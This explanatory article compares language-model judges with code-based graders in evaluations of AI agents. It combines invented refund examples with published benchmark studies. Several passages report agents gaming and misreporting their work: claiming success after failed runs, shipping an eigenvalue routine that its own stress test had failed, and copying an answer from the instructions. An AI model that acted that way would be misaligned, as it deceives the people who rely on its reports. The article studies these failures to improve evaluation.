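# Language-model judges and deterministic graders: why they disagree about AI agents' decisions, and whether fluent writing hides bad economic choices

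## What do a language-model judge and a deterministic grader each check?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to do things like search a mailbox, change a customer record, issue a payment or run a program. It chooses each step based on the result of the last one. Developers and researchers test agents on hundreds or thousands of tasks, and software does most of the grading. One kind of grading software, a deterministic grader, is code that inspects what the agent did and always gives the same grade to the same recorded run. The other kind, a judge, is a second language model that reads some record of the run and returns a verdict.

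A language-model judge and a deterministic grader can disagree because an agent both changes things and writes about what it has changed. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent may say at the end of the conversation that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

### A run as a sequence of states

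The state of an environment is everything it stores at a given moment: database rows, files, account balances. An action is something the agent does to it, usually a call to a tool. The environment's own software then works out the next state:

s(t+1) = T(s(t), a(t))

Here s(t) is the state at step t, a(t) is the action, and T, the transition function, is the ordinary code of the booking system or payment service. *AGENTMERCURY* (Jeong and Yoon, 2026) uses this notation for the simulated companies in which it trains agents. The agents receive observations, such as the text a tool returns, but have no direct access to the state. They choose each action based on their previous actions and the observations so far.

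A trajectory is the full record of a run, including its messages, tool calls and results. Jeong and Yoon also include the successive states, which a plain log of messages and tool results may leave out. Because T is fixed code, the same starting state and actions always lead to the same final state, so a developer can replay a run and grade it again later.

### One refund, three checks

Suppose a customer asks a support agent for a refund on an $80 kettle. Company rules require the agent to verify the customer's identity before paying, and cap refunds at $100. At the start, the ticket is open and the database holds no refund. A correct run verifies the customer, pays $80 and closes the ticket. (The identity check and the cap come from a sample task in Anthropic's guide; the kettle and the runs below are invented.)

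A final-state check reads the database after the last action. It tests whether this order now has one refund of $80 and whether the ticket's status is "resolved". A transition check compares the state before and after each action, so it can test whether the payment added one refund record to the right account and altered no other. Both are state checks. A policy check tests whether the actions followed the stated rules, which here means that the identity check came before the payment and the amount did not exceed $100.

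| Run (invented) | Final state | Each transition | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Verifies, pays $80, closes the ticket | pass | pass | pass |
| B. Pays $80 and closes the ticket without verifying | pass | pass | fail |
| C. Verifies, pays a stranger $80, reverses it, pays the customer, closes the ticket | pass | fail | pass |
| D. Verifies, writes that the money is on its way, closes the ticket, pays nothing | fail | pass | pass |

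Run B leaves the database as the final-state check requires, and only the policy check catches the agent's fault. Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar (2026), in *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)*, make the same point about restricted tools: an agent that reaches the right answer by using a tool it wasn't allowed to use is still at fault. Run C passes the policy check because neither written rule covers whose account receives the money. In run D, the agent's changes were all proper, but it failed to make one that was needed.

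None of the three checks compares the refund with the alternatives, either. If a replacement kettle would have suited the customer better and cost the company less, the refund was a dominated decision, meaning another available choice was at least as good on every counted attribute and better on at least one. Code can detect a dominated decision, or compute the regret (how much worse the choice is than the best permitted one), only if its author has listed the options and their values.

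### State checks in current benchmarks

*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) grades agents by final state alone. The benchmark draws on workflows at Zapier, a company that links business applications. Its 600 public tasks and larger private set span 47 simulated applications. In one task, a Zoom meeting and a calendar event overlap. The agent must find the priority policy in a spreadsheet, mark the lower-priority meeting as rescheduled in its title, and post a summary with both meetings' identifiers to a Slack channel.

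The grader compares the contents of each application with what the task requires, using exact string matches and structural tests. It does not check the steps the agent took, and it gives no partial credit. Some assertions are negative, so a run fails if, for example, the agent emails the whole company to be sure of reaching one person. Where a task calls for judgement, such as how promising a sales lead is, the agent must record its decision as a score, a status or a routing choice so that code can check it.

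Shepard and Salimans also counted how often a model claimed success at the end of a failed run. In their April 2026 tests, Anthropic's Opus did so in 72% of failed runs, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 in 84% and Google's Gemini in 91%. A grader that relied on the closing message would have passed most of these failed runs.

AgentMercury applies the idea to training. Jeong and Yoon generated 4,783 simulated business environments, and from them a training set of 43,300 tasks. Each task has two to ten assertions, 5.4 on average. An assertion checks that a record exists, that a field equals a given value, or that a field differs from a given value. The environments also have standing rules that span several services, such as a rule that an event in one system must lead to a record in another. The environment does not create that record for the agent, so the grader can check afterwards whether the agent did.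 The settings for the training reward also list a language-model judge, so code does not do all the grading.

A deterministic grader gives the same output the same grade every time, but that grade can be wrong. Suppose the company allows refunds up to and including $100, but the refund check is coded as "less than 100". It would fail a proper $100 refund every time. Code-based graders can also reject valid solutions that their authors didn't expect, which Anthropic lists among their weaknesses. The agent may still succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, because only the grading is repeatable.

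### How a judge reaches a verdict

You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write the basic form of a judge as a function:

ŷ = J(x, C)

The verdict ŷ depends on x, the item under evaluation, and on C, the context that the developer supplies with it (instructions, a rubric and perhaps a reference answer). The developer also chooses x, which may be the agent's final answer alone, the answer with an explanation, the whole trajectory, or a copy of the files and records that the agent left behind.

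In run D, a judge that has only the closing message reads a clear statement that the money is on its way, with nothing to contradict it. Given the trajectory, the same judge can notice that no payment call appears. To fault the missing identity check in run B, the judge also needs C to contain the rule. You and colleagues point out that database records, workspace files and the results of running code often lie outside the supplied text, so the judge has to infer those facts, and a run can look complete in that text but contradict the environment.

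Some developers therefore give the judge tools to open files, query a database or run a program before it decides. That removes part of the handicap, but the model still chooses what to inspect and how to interpret what it finds. With a state check, the developer fixes both in advance.

A language-model judge checks the criteria in its rubric. In Anthropic's sample refund task, code checks the refund, the ticket, the identity verification and the amount, while a judge decides whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and based its reply on the policy it had looked up. The first two of the judge's criteria are about the writing, so the judge is right to reward good writing when grading them. It becomes a problem if good writing also improves the judge's verdict on whether the action was right.

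A judge may grade a single run, as pass or fail or out of ten, or it may compare two runs and pick the better one. A comparison doesn't establish that either run is acceptable, because the judge still picks a winner when both agents skip the identity check.

Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) grade 90 of the 100 everyday tasks in *ShellBench* with a judge and the other ten with code tests. They chose a judge because the tasks allow open-ended answers, which string checks handle badly. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, is also an agent. It opens the files that the tested agent created or changed and decides one true-or-false criterion per turn, without access to the reference answer. A run passes only if it meets every criterion, and a typical task has seven or eight.

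In one ShellBench task, an agent must recommend a restaurant that suits four people's budgets, allergies and timetables, and name the files it based the choice on. Of 531 attempts, 522 picked the right restaurant but only 152 passed. Another 331 failed only because their notes didn't name their sources, and they received the same grade as a recommendation for a restaurant that was closed that night. The judge had applied the rubric as written. The author of a rubric decides what counts, as the author of a code check does, but a rubric's wording leaves more room for interpretation.

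### Why the same judge can change its verdict

Language models usually pick each word partly by chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Setting it to zero, which should make the model always pick the most likely word, makes a judge's verdicts more repeatable, but not completely so. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two older OpenAI models at temperatures of 1 and 0. At the lower temperature, the rate at which repeated verdicts flipped fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

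In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each on identical inputs at temperature zero. The main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a flip rate of 4.9% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 user prompts on which the judge compares two answers. Across judges, the rate ranged from 0.13% to 9.7%. Ayyagari suspects small rounding differences that arise when a server processes many requests together, along with differences in how it routes them, but did not isolate the cause. The flips occurred on a minority of items and largely cancelled out in the totals, and the main judge put the same models in its top three, top five and so on in all ten runs.

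These verdicts were on text answers, not agents' runs. In a study closer to the agent case, Koc and colleagues had the judge grade 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly, and six received both a pass and a fail. All-or-nothing grading adds to the risk of inconsistent grades, because a different verdict on one criterion can turn a pass into a fail.

### Counting a judge's errors

Researchers evaluate a judge by comparing its verdict on each run with a reference label for the same run, which comes from execution, a state check or an expert. The comparison yields four counts, shown below with invented numbers for 200 runs.

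| Invented counts | Reference label: success | Reference label: failure |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes the run | 108 | 24 |
| Judge fails the run | 12 | 56 |
| Total | 120 | 80 |

A false acceptance is a run that the judge passes and the reference label fails. There are 24 among 80 failed runs, a rate of 30%. A false rejection is the reverse, and 12 among 120 successful runs make a rate of 10%. The Youden index subtracts the judge's acceptance rate on failed runs from its acceptance rate on successful ones:

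108/120 − 24/80 = 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60

A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that passes runs at random scores 0. A judge with a negative score passes failed runs at a higher rate than successful ones. All these figures depend on the reference label being correct. If the label comes from the refund check with the typing error, a judge's correct decision to pass a $100 refund appears in the table as a false acceptance.

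Accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the label, is 82% here, but it depends heavily on how many runs succeed. If a weaker agent succeeded in only 20 of 200 runs, a judge that failed every run without reading it would be 90% accurate, with a Youden index of 0. The judge from the table would keep its index of 0.60, but it would pass 18 successful runs and 54 failed ones, so three quarters of its passes would be wrong.

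*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from safety testing at Meta, where 8.3% of the 1,000 items broke the rules. One judge caught 76% of the violations and the other caught 57%. The second judge had higher accuracy (0.90 against 0.85) because it raised fewer false alarms on the harmless items, which were the large majority, but the first had a higher Youden index (0.61 against 0.49).

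Collot and colleagues also show what the index means for a comparison of two agents. If an agent truly succeeds in a share x of its runs, the judge will report

y = (acceptance rate on successes) × x + (acceptance rate on failures) × (1 − x)

So, on average, the gap between two agents' scores equals the true gap multiplied by the Youden index. With the invented judge above, agents that succeed in 60% and 40% of runs would receive scores of 66% and 54%. The gap falls from 20 points to 12, but the better agent stays ahead.

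The result holds only if the judge makes errors at the same rates for both agents. Suppose the weaker agent describes its failed runs so persuasively that the judge passes 50% of them instead of 30%. Its score becomes 0.90 × 0.40 + 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.66, the same as the better agent's.

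## How often do they disagree, and in which direction?

When researchers grade the same agent runs both ways and report the direction of the errors, the judge usually passes too many runs. How often it disagrees with code or experts varies much more, depending on the tasks, how much of the run the judge sees, and what the researcher counts. A judge can do well on single checks, worse on whole runs, and well again on ranking agents.

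### Evidence that never reaches the judge

In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) built 1,000 tasks for agents that operate desktop software through screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. The tasks span 33 applications, including a spreadsheet, web browsers and a 3D modelling program. Each task has a verifier, a deterministic grader that reads the application's own records, such as the cells of a saved workbook.

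To compare the verifiers with a judge, Wei and colleagues sampled 120 tasks and used human annotators' verdicts on the completed runs as reference labels. The verifier and the judge then applied the same checklist to each run. The judge read the agent's reasoning and list of actions, picked the steps most likely to hold evidence on each item, and looked at the screenshots from those steps. It could also request more screenshots. Wei and colleagues don't name the judge's underlying model.

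The judge's verdict differed from the human verdict on 25 of the 120 tasks, and the verifier's differed on seven. On single checklist items, the judge differed from the annotators 7.8% of the time and the verifier 2.7%. The gap is larger for whole tasks because tasks in the benchmark have about seven items on average, and one wrong item can flip the verdict on the whole task.

Wei and colleagues attribute the gap to what the judge can see. In one of their examples, the agent is supposed to enter "alpha" and "beta" in two adjacent spreadsheet cells but types both words into one. The screenshot looks nearly right, especially if the grid lines are thin, while the workbook records what each cell contains. In the other, a terminal contains an error message and an output file is missing. A screenshot captures only the lines on screen, so the judge has to infer the rest.

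Both examples are failed runs that could pass for successes. But Wei and colleagues don't say how many of the judge's 25 disagreements were false acceptances, so their study doesn't establish which direction is more common. They also didn't test their explanation by rerunning the judge with access to the application's files.

The comparison favours code in two ways. Wei and colleagues excluded 17 generated tasks that code couldn't fully check, such as those that required deciding whether an arrow in a diagram joins the right two boxes. They also repaired the verifiers beforehand. On the same 120 tasks, the verifiers agreed with the annotators 85.2% of the time before the repairs and 94.1% after, compared with 79% for the judge, so more than half of the final lead came from the repairs. During debugging, the verifiers and a language-model evaluator disagreed on at least one item in 159 of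 450 simple tasks, and Wei and colleagues traced 76 of those cases to faults in the verifiers.

### Too generous or too strict?

The best-known data on the direction of disagreement come from AgentRewardBench (Lù et al., 2025), a collection of web-browsing runs labeled by experts. Language-model judges overestimated how often the agents succeeded, while rule-based graders underestimated it, as one would expect if the rules reject valid but unforeseen solutions.

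The judges in that study ran on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so their scores are now history. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, returned to the data but ran no new judges on it. He re-analysed the verdicts of the 15 released evaluators, 14 of them language models, on 1,106 runs by four agents. According to the experts, the agents succeeded in 17% to 33% of their runs. (Two experts agreed on 89.3% of the 84 runs that both had labelled, so the labels are themselves imperfect.)

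Li compared the agents in pairs. The evaluators accepted 13.0% of failed runs on tasks that both agents failed, and 21.8% on tasks that only one agent failed. They rejected successful runs at least as often, about 20% to 23% of the time.

These rates are consistent with the finding that judges overestimate success, because most of the runs were failures. A judge with fixed error rates can overestimate how often weak agents succeed and underestimate how often strong ones do. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of successful runs and 16% of failed ones, which is close to Li's figures. If an agent succeeds in 25 of 100 runs, the judge passes 20 of the successes and 12 of the 75 failures, for a total of 32, which is seven too many. If a better agent succeeds in 75 of 100 runs, the same judge passes 60 successes and four failures, for a total of 64, which is 11 too few.

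More recent judges were much more generous on a different kind of task. Li also tested judges on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents submit patches (proposed changes to the code) for real software problems from GitHub. His main analysis covers 250 problems and 35 agents, each pairing a version of one simple agent program with a model. The reference label comes from running the project's tests on the patch. The judges saw only the project's name, the problem description and the patch, and they couldn't run anything.

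| Judge | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 22.2% |

The figures are medians across the 35 agents. All three judges accepted failures at a higher rate than they rejected successes, so their leniency doesn't depend on a large number of failed runs. GPT-6 Sol rejected more of both the good and the bad patches than the other two did. These medians imply a Youden index of roughly 0.2 for the two more lenient judges and 0.4 for GPT-6 Sol. The rates also varied widely between agents, which matters when judge scores are used to pick the best agent.

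The web judges saw screenshots or a text outline of the page, while the code judges had to predict from a patch how a program would behave. The tasks, models and reference labels also differed, so we can't tell from Li's two sets of results what caused the difference between them, or conclude that judges have become worse since 2025.

Li also examined which failures the judges accepted and found opposite patterns in the two datasets. On the web tasks, the judges accepted 12.4% of failures when no other agent had solved the task, and 23% to 26% when at least one had. This may be because failures on solvable tasks are near misses that look like solutions. Li predicted the same pattern for code but found the reverse. He estimates that false acceptance falls by 38 to 48 points, depending on the judge, as the share of other agents that solved the problem goes from none to all. Bad patches may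 be easier to recognise on problems that many agents can solve, though Li notes that task difficulty, the form of the patches and errors in the reference labels could also contribute.

### A good reply after a wrong action

A developer can also use a judge to grade what the agent writes and code to grade what it does. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) does this for 555 tasks in simulated customer-management systems, where agents take payments, change bookings and answer support requests. Each task has its own requirements, which may cover the tools the agent must call, the arguments it must pass (such as the amount and the account), the order of the calls, the system's final state and the content of the reply. Some tasks also forbid certain actions or protect certain records. A run succeeds only if it meets every requirement.

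The response grader, GPT-5 mini, is a judge in the sense used here. It receives the user's instruction, the criteria for the reply and the agent's visible messages, but no tool calls, tool results or database records. For each criterion, it answers yes or no and quotes a supporting passage, and a program checks that the quotation occurs in the conversation. Code handles everything else, and the judge can't overrule it.

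Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest overall score of the 16 systems tested. The judge passed its replies on 371 of the 402 tasks that had a criterion for the reply (92.3%), and Gemini met all the requirements on 464 of the full 555 tasks (83.6%). These percentages can't be compared directly because they cover different sets of tasks, so Banerjee and colleagues count the 153 tasks without a reply criterion as passes, which brings the reply-only score to 524 of 555 (94.4%). On the 60 tasks that make up the remaining difference, the reply failed no criterion the judge was given, but Gemini failed at least one other requirement. The gap was between 10.5 and 11.0 points for the four systems compared this way. The check on required actions alone removed 45 to 50 tasks.

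In one such run, the agent charged a customer $15.50 twice. Its replies were acceptable, and it had called the required tools in the required order. Only the state check caught the error, because the customer's loyalty balance was 310 points instead of 155.

The judge's job was to decide whether the reply contained what it should, and it may have been right on all 60 tasks. The gap measures what a developer would miss by grading only the reply. The design also determines the gap's direction, since adding requirements can lower a pass rate but never raise it.

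In the opposite direction, each system had between 14 and 34 tasks that failed on the reply even though code found no fault in the actions, the arguments or the required final state. An agent can do the right thing and then explain it badly, which a state check can't detect.

### Good rankings from poor verdicts

*CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like much closer agreement. Its 600 tasks give an agent conflicting information, often from other agents. For example, a colleague may report that a software release is working while a dashboard shows that it has failed. Code decides 1,147 of the scored checks, such as whether the agent opened a particular image or recorded an approval. A judge decides the other 2,137 by the majority of three votes, such as whether a report states the correct finding. The paper ranks ten models by pass rate on each set of checks.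 The two rankings have a correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation.

A high correlation between rankings is compatible with many wrong verdicts on single runs. The invented agents below have ten runs each.

| Agent (invented) | Actual successes | Successes the judge fails | Failures the judge passes | Successes the judge reports | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
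| A | 8 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| B | 5 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The judge puts the agents in the right order, so the rank correlation is 1, but it is wrong about 11 of the 30 runs. For agent B, four of the ten verdicts are wrong, but the false acceptances and false rejections cancel out, so the total is right. The judge would lead a developer to the right choice between A and C, but it would be wrong more than a third of the time about whether a particular refund had gone through.

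Li reports both kinds of agreement for the same SWE-bench runs. He compared rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The judges' rankings of the 35 agents scored between 0.71 and 0.79 against the ranking by tests, so they ordered roughly 85% to 90% of pairs as the tests did. The same judges accepted 40% to 66% of the median agent's failed patches. The rankings still agreed this well partly because the agents' true success rates ranged from 20% to 78%, and a spread that wide can preserve most of the order despite many errors.

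Such a comparison isn't possible for CLASHarness, because the judged and coded checks test different requirements and Lai and colleagues had no humans review the judge's verdicts. All three of the judge's votes agreed 97.5% of the time, but a judge can repeat the same mistake three times. The correlation of 0.90 may mean only that models good at one kind of requirement tend to be good at the other. That pattern doesn't hold for single checks, where Lai and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.02) between locating the visual evidence and resolving the conflict.

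The figure also depends on how one counts unfinished work. Some agents ran out of steps before reaching every judged check. Recalculating from the published pass rates reproduces 0.90 only if those checks are left out. Counting them as failures lowers the correlation to about 0.70, largely because two of Google's Flash models fall several places in the ranking on judged checks. The 0.90 is also not directly comparable with Li's figures, because it matches a different coefficient, Spearman's. Kendall's coefficient for the same ten models is 0.78.

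Accurate verdicts can also produce a wrong ranking. Suppose two agents succeed in 85 and 83 of 100 runs. A judge that wrongly fails three of the better agent's successes and wrongly passes three of the other's failures is 97% accurate, but it reports 82 successes for the better agent and 86 for the other. Such reversals are most likely when the agents' success rates are close. Li compared six pairs of agents on AgentRewardBench for each of 15 evaluators, and four of the 90 comparisons came out in the wrong order. In three of them, GPT-4o mini's verdicts put GPT-4o ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the experts had Claude ahead by 1.7 points. In the fourth, the rule-based grader reversed a gap of nine points.

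### The studies side by side

The last column of the table mixes agreement rates, error rates, pass rates and a correlation, so averaging them would be meaningless.

| Study | Runs | Reference label | What the judge saw | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | 120 desktop tasks | Human annotators | Reasoning, action list, selected screenshots | Matched the human verdict: judge 95, code 113 |
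| Li, on AgentRewardBench | 1,106 web runs | Experts | Screenshots or page text, depending on the judge | False acceptance 13–22%, false rejection 20–23%, by type of task |
| Li, on SWE-bench Verified | 8,743 attempts by 35 agents | Project tests | Problem description and patch | Median false acceptance 40–66%, false rejection 10–22%; Kendall correlation of rankings 0.71–0.79 |
| Banerjee and colleagues | 555 business tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash | None for the judge's own verdicts | Instruction and visible replies | Pass rate 94.4% on the reply alone, 83.6% on all requirements |
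| Lai and colleagues | 600 conflict tasks, ten models | None for the judge's own verdicts | Messages and files the agent produced | Correlation of rankings on judged and coded checks 0.90 |

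## When they disagree, which one is wrong?

A disagreement between a judge and a deterministic grader doesn't by itself show that the judge is wrong. The grader may be faulty, the two may measure different things, or the task may have more than one reasonable reading. All of these can happen in the refund example.

| Run (invented) | Judge | Code check | Why they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent writes that the money is on its way but pays nothing | pass | fail | The judge is wrong |
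| The agent pays a permitted $100 refund, but the check accepts only amounts below $100 | pass | fail | The check is wrong |
| The agent pays the right amount without verifying the customer, and the check reads only the database | fail | pass | They measure different things |
| A customer with two orders asks for a refund on "today's order", and the agent refunds the one the check doesn't expect | pass | fail | The task is ambiguous |

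A researcher who used the check as the reference label would count all four as errors by the judge. The verdicts alone aren't enough to tell the causes apart, because three of the four rows show the same combination of pass and fail.

### Tests that reject correct programs

SWE-bench Verified, which had the highest false acceptance rates in Li's study, has tests with known faults. Each problem comes from a bug report that a project's developers have resolved. One set of tests fails on the old code and passes once the bug is fixed, and another checks that the rest of the program still works. The agent sees neither set. In 2024, software engineers screened 1,699 candidate problems for OpenAI, with three reviewing each one, and OpenAI kept 500.

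OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem independently, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. The tests required one particular implementation in 35.5% of the problems and checked for features that the problem description didn't mention in another 18.8%. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

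In one problem, a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs ignores type hints, and the agent has to make the tool read them. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the original developer wrote as part of the fix. That name isn't in the problem description, so a correct patch that uses a different one fails with an import error. A judge that accepted such a patch would be right, but its decision would be counted as a false acceptance.

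In another problem, the developers had fixed three bugs in a mathematical function at once. The tests cover all three, but the description covers only one. OpenAI's models often fixed that one and failed the tests for the other two.

The review started from problems that a model tended to fail. Tests that reject correct patches will be concentrated among those problems, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but at least 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, are faulty. The review also provides little evidence about tests that accept wrong patches, because a model is less likely to fail problems with such tests.

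These faults may help explain why Li's judges accepted failed patches much more often on problems that no other agent had solved. If a test rejects nearly every correct patch, few agents will pass it, and a judge that approves those patches will look too lenient. This is an inference from the two studies together, and neither tested it.

A faulty test can also reward memory. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI's staff considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it knew the parameter from the project's release notes.

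OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It then audited SWE-bench Pro too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation because tasks taken from real projects had turned out to be too strict, too vague or misleading.

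### Tests that accept faulty work

A final-state check can pass an agent that does nothing. If a customer asks for a refund that company rules forbid, the correct final database is the same as the initial one, and an idle agent leaves it that way. Li cites research by Zhu and colleagues (2025) showing that agents making no real attempt at a task can earn reward on tau-bench, a customer-service benchmark that compares the final database with the correct one.

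Tests can also try too few inputs. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, describe a program that earned full reward on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks, although it broke a condition printed in the task. The agent had to write a fast routine that takes a square matrix A, up to 10 by 10, and returns its dominant eigenvalue λ and a matching eigenvector v. An eigenvector is a vector that the matrix only stretches or shrinks, so the task required that

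Av = λv

up to a small rounding tolerance. For a 2-by-2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the agent's program returned the vector (b, λ − a) whenever b was not zero. The formula is correct in exact arithmetic. But a computer stores only about 16 significant digits, and the verifier found a matrix for which that isn't enough:

A = [−5.4 × 10²³, −5.4 × 10²³; −0.53, 0.93]

λ and a differ by less than one, but the computer's number format can only represent values of that size about 67 million apart. The program therefore computed λ − a as exactly zero and returned a vector proportional to (1, 0). In the required comparison, the second entries were 0.53 and 0, so the condition failed. The standard routine that the agent was trying to beat meets the condition on the same matrix.

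The benchmark's two correctness tests used the same random seed, so both tried the same single matrix of each size. A speed test generated 100 more matrices per size but didn't check the answers. The agent's own stress test had reported a failure on a 2-by-2 matrix, but the agent delivered the program anyway.

Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the agent satisfied the grader without doing the task. The term fits, although a matrix with entries near 10²³ is an extreme input. The finding is persuasive mainly because anyone can run the program on that matrix and see the result. In their verifier, language models derive the requirements from the task statement without seeing the agent's account of its work, then propose and run checks. Ordinary code computes the verdict and can fail a run only on conclusive evidence.

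### Recorded passes that don't survive a second grading

Even when the test is sound, the recorded grade may not match the saved work. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) re-ran the grading code on files saved by five agents. The study covered 108 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional assignments, and the researchers could re-run the code for 97 of them.

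| Agent's model | Recorded passes | Failed when regraded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 2 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 22 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 18 | 8 |

In total, 36 of 102 recorded passes became failures. One or two recorded failures per model became passes. Sediqin and colleagues also list many partial scores as contradictions, but only because their method requires full marks for a pass.

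Chance in the regrading can't explain the reversals, since five repetitions on the same files gave identical verdicts on every task. A reversal still doesn't show which grade was right. The saved files may be incomplete, or the grader may depend on something that was present during the original run. The new verdict also depends partly on a language model, which labels how serious each kind of failed check is before code applies the labels. A reversed pass is a good reason for a developer to inspect the files.

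Regrading can confirm a pass that the agent didn't earn. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out how to annotate a genetic variant. It scored 1.0, and regrading confirmed the score, but the agent had copied the answer from the task's instructions instead of computing it as the task required. When Sediqin and colleagues ran the agent on the task five more times, it scored 1, 1, 0, 1 and 0.

They checked each recorded pass against four conditions: regrading confirmed it, the answer came from traceable work, the agent made no serious false claim about its work, and five new runs stayed in the same score band. Only 19 of 84 passes met all four. The grader was not necessarily wrong about the other 65, since an unstable agent may have done the task properly on the recorded attempt. Thirty-four passes met the regrading and repetition conditions, which don't depend on a judge's view of the agent's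 conduct.

### A rule that leaves no trace in the database

Both graders can work as designed and still rank two agents in opposite orders. Li had four judges grade 1,240 tau-bench conversations from two older agents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Each agent attempted 155 airline and retail tasks four times. On the retail tasks, the database reward put Claude nine points ahead (71.1% to 62.0%). Three judges also preferred Claude, but the fourth, GPT-6 Sol, put GPT-4o ahead by 17.8 points, with a 95% interval of 11.8 to 24.1.

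Under the benchmark's written policy, an agent should not call a tool and reply to the user in the same turn. Writing "I'll look up your order" while making the lookup would break this rule. All of Claude's conversations contained such turns, and its successful retail conversations averaged 7.4 each. GPT-4o's successful retail conversations averaged 0.5, and more than half had none. Breaking the rule doesn't affect the reward because it doesn't change the final database.

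Li gave the judges the whole policy and told them that success required following it. GPT-6 Sol was therefore entitled to fail conversations that the reward passed. In the refund example's terms, it applied a policy check, while the benchmark applied a final-state check.

To find out whether the rule caused the reversal, Li searched the judge's explanations for mentions of it. GPT-6 Sol rejected 350 of Claude's successful conversations across both domains and cited the rule in 31.7% of those rejections. It cited the rule in none of its 236 rejections of GPT-4o's successful conversations.

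Li's success rates imply about 391 successful conversations for Claude and 348 for GPT-4o, so the judge, GPT-6 Sol, rejected roughly 90% of Claude's successes and 68% of GPT-4o's. If it had passed the 111 conversations where it cited the rule, its rejection rate for Claude would have fallen to 61%, below the rate for GPT-4o. The rule could therefore explain why the judge rejected a larger share of Claude's successes, but not why it rejected so many overall, because it rejected two thirds of GPT-4o's without mentioning the rule.

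Li did this analysis after seeing the results. The explanation a judge writes may not be the real cause of its verdict, and the judge might also have rejected some of the 111 conversations for other reasons.

Whether GPT-6 Sol was wrong depends on what the developer wants to measure. It predicted the database reward poorly, but a developer who cares about the rule would want those violations reported. Code can report them more reliably, and Li used a script to count the turns that broke the rule. A developer who doesn't care about the rule should remove it from the judge's instructions. Li argues that developers have to make this choice before they try to correct the judge's scores.

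### Tasks with more than one reading

A better check can't settle a disagreement over what an ambiguous task meant. One fault OpenAI lists in the original SWE-bench is that many task descriptions allowed several valid interpretations, but the tests accepted only one. Engineers screened the Verified set to remove such problems, but some remained.

The eigenvalue task could be disputed in a similar way. It limits the number of rows and columns but not the size of the entries, so read literally, it covers the matrix that broke the program. A defender of the agent could reply that the task's author plainly had ordinary matrices in mind, since the tests use nothing else.

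A literal reading can be the worse one. Sun and colleagues also used their verifier to pick the best of five runs on each of 89 tasks. On 36 tasks, some runs had passed the benchmark's tests and others had failed, and the verifier ranked a passing run first, or joint first, on 30 of them. In two of the six misses, it read a clause too literally and rejected the only passing run. In two more, it approved a failing run after relying on checks tied to the state the agent had left behind. In the last two, it couldn't run the decisive checks.

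### A second model examines disputed patches

Li tried to estimate how many of his judges' apparent errors on SWE-bench Verified were really errors in the tests. He gave 489 of the agents' patches to GPT-5.5, a model that had not been one of the judges. With each patch, he included the bug report, the developers' own patch and test changes, and the list of tests that had to pass. He withheld whether the agent's patch had passed and what the judges had decided.

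| Test result and judges' verdict | Patches examined | GPT-5.5 disputed the test result |
|---|---|---|
| Failed the tests, most judges accepted | 175 | 41 (23.4%) |
| Passed the tests, most judges rejected | 175 | 86 (49.1%) |
| Failed the tests, all judges rejected | 69 | 2 (2.9%) |
| Passed the tests, all judges accepted | 70 | 2 (2.9%) |

GPT-5.5's verdicts matched the tests on about three quarters of the patches where the judges had seemed too lenient, and on about half of those where they had seemed too strict. For 18 of the 41 disputed failures, its explanations mentioned that the tests might require something more specific than the bug report did, which is the fault OpenAI's engineers found most often.

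Li deliberately picked many disputed patches, so the percentages can't be averaged into an error rate for the benchmark. He used the percentages to adjust the judges' error rates across all the patches. The average false acceptance rate fell from 58.9% to 56.7% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, from 60.6% to 56.6% for GPT-5 mini and from 36.7% to 34.3% for GPT-6 Sol. If GPT-5.5 is roughly right, faulty labels explain only a small part of the judges' leniency.

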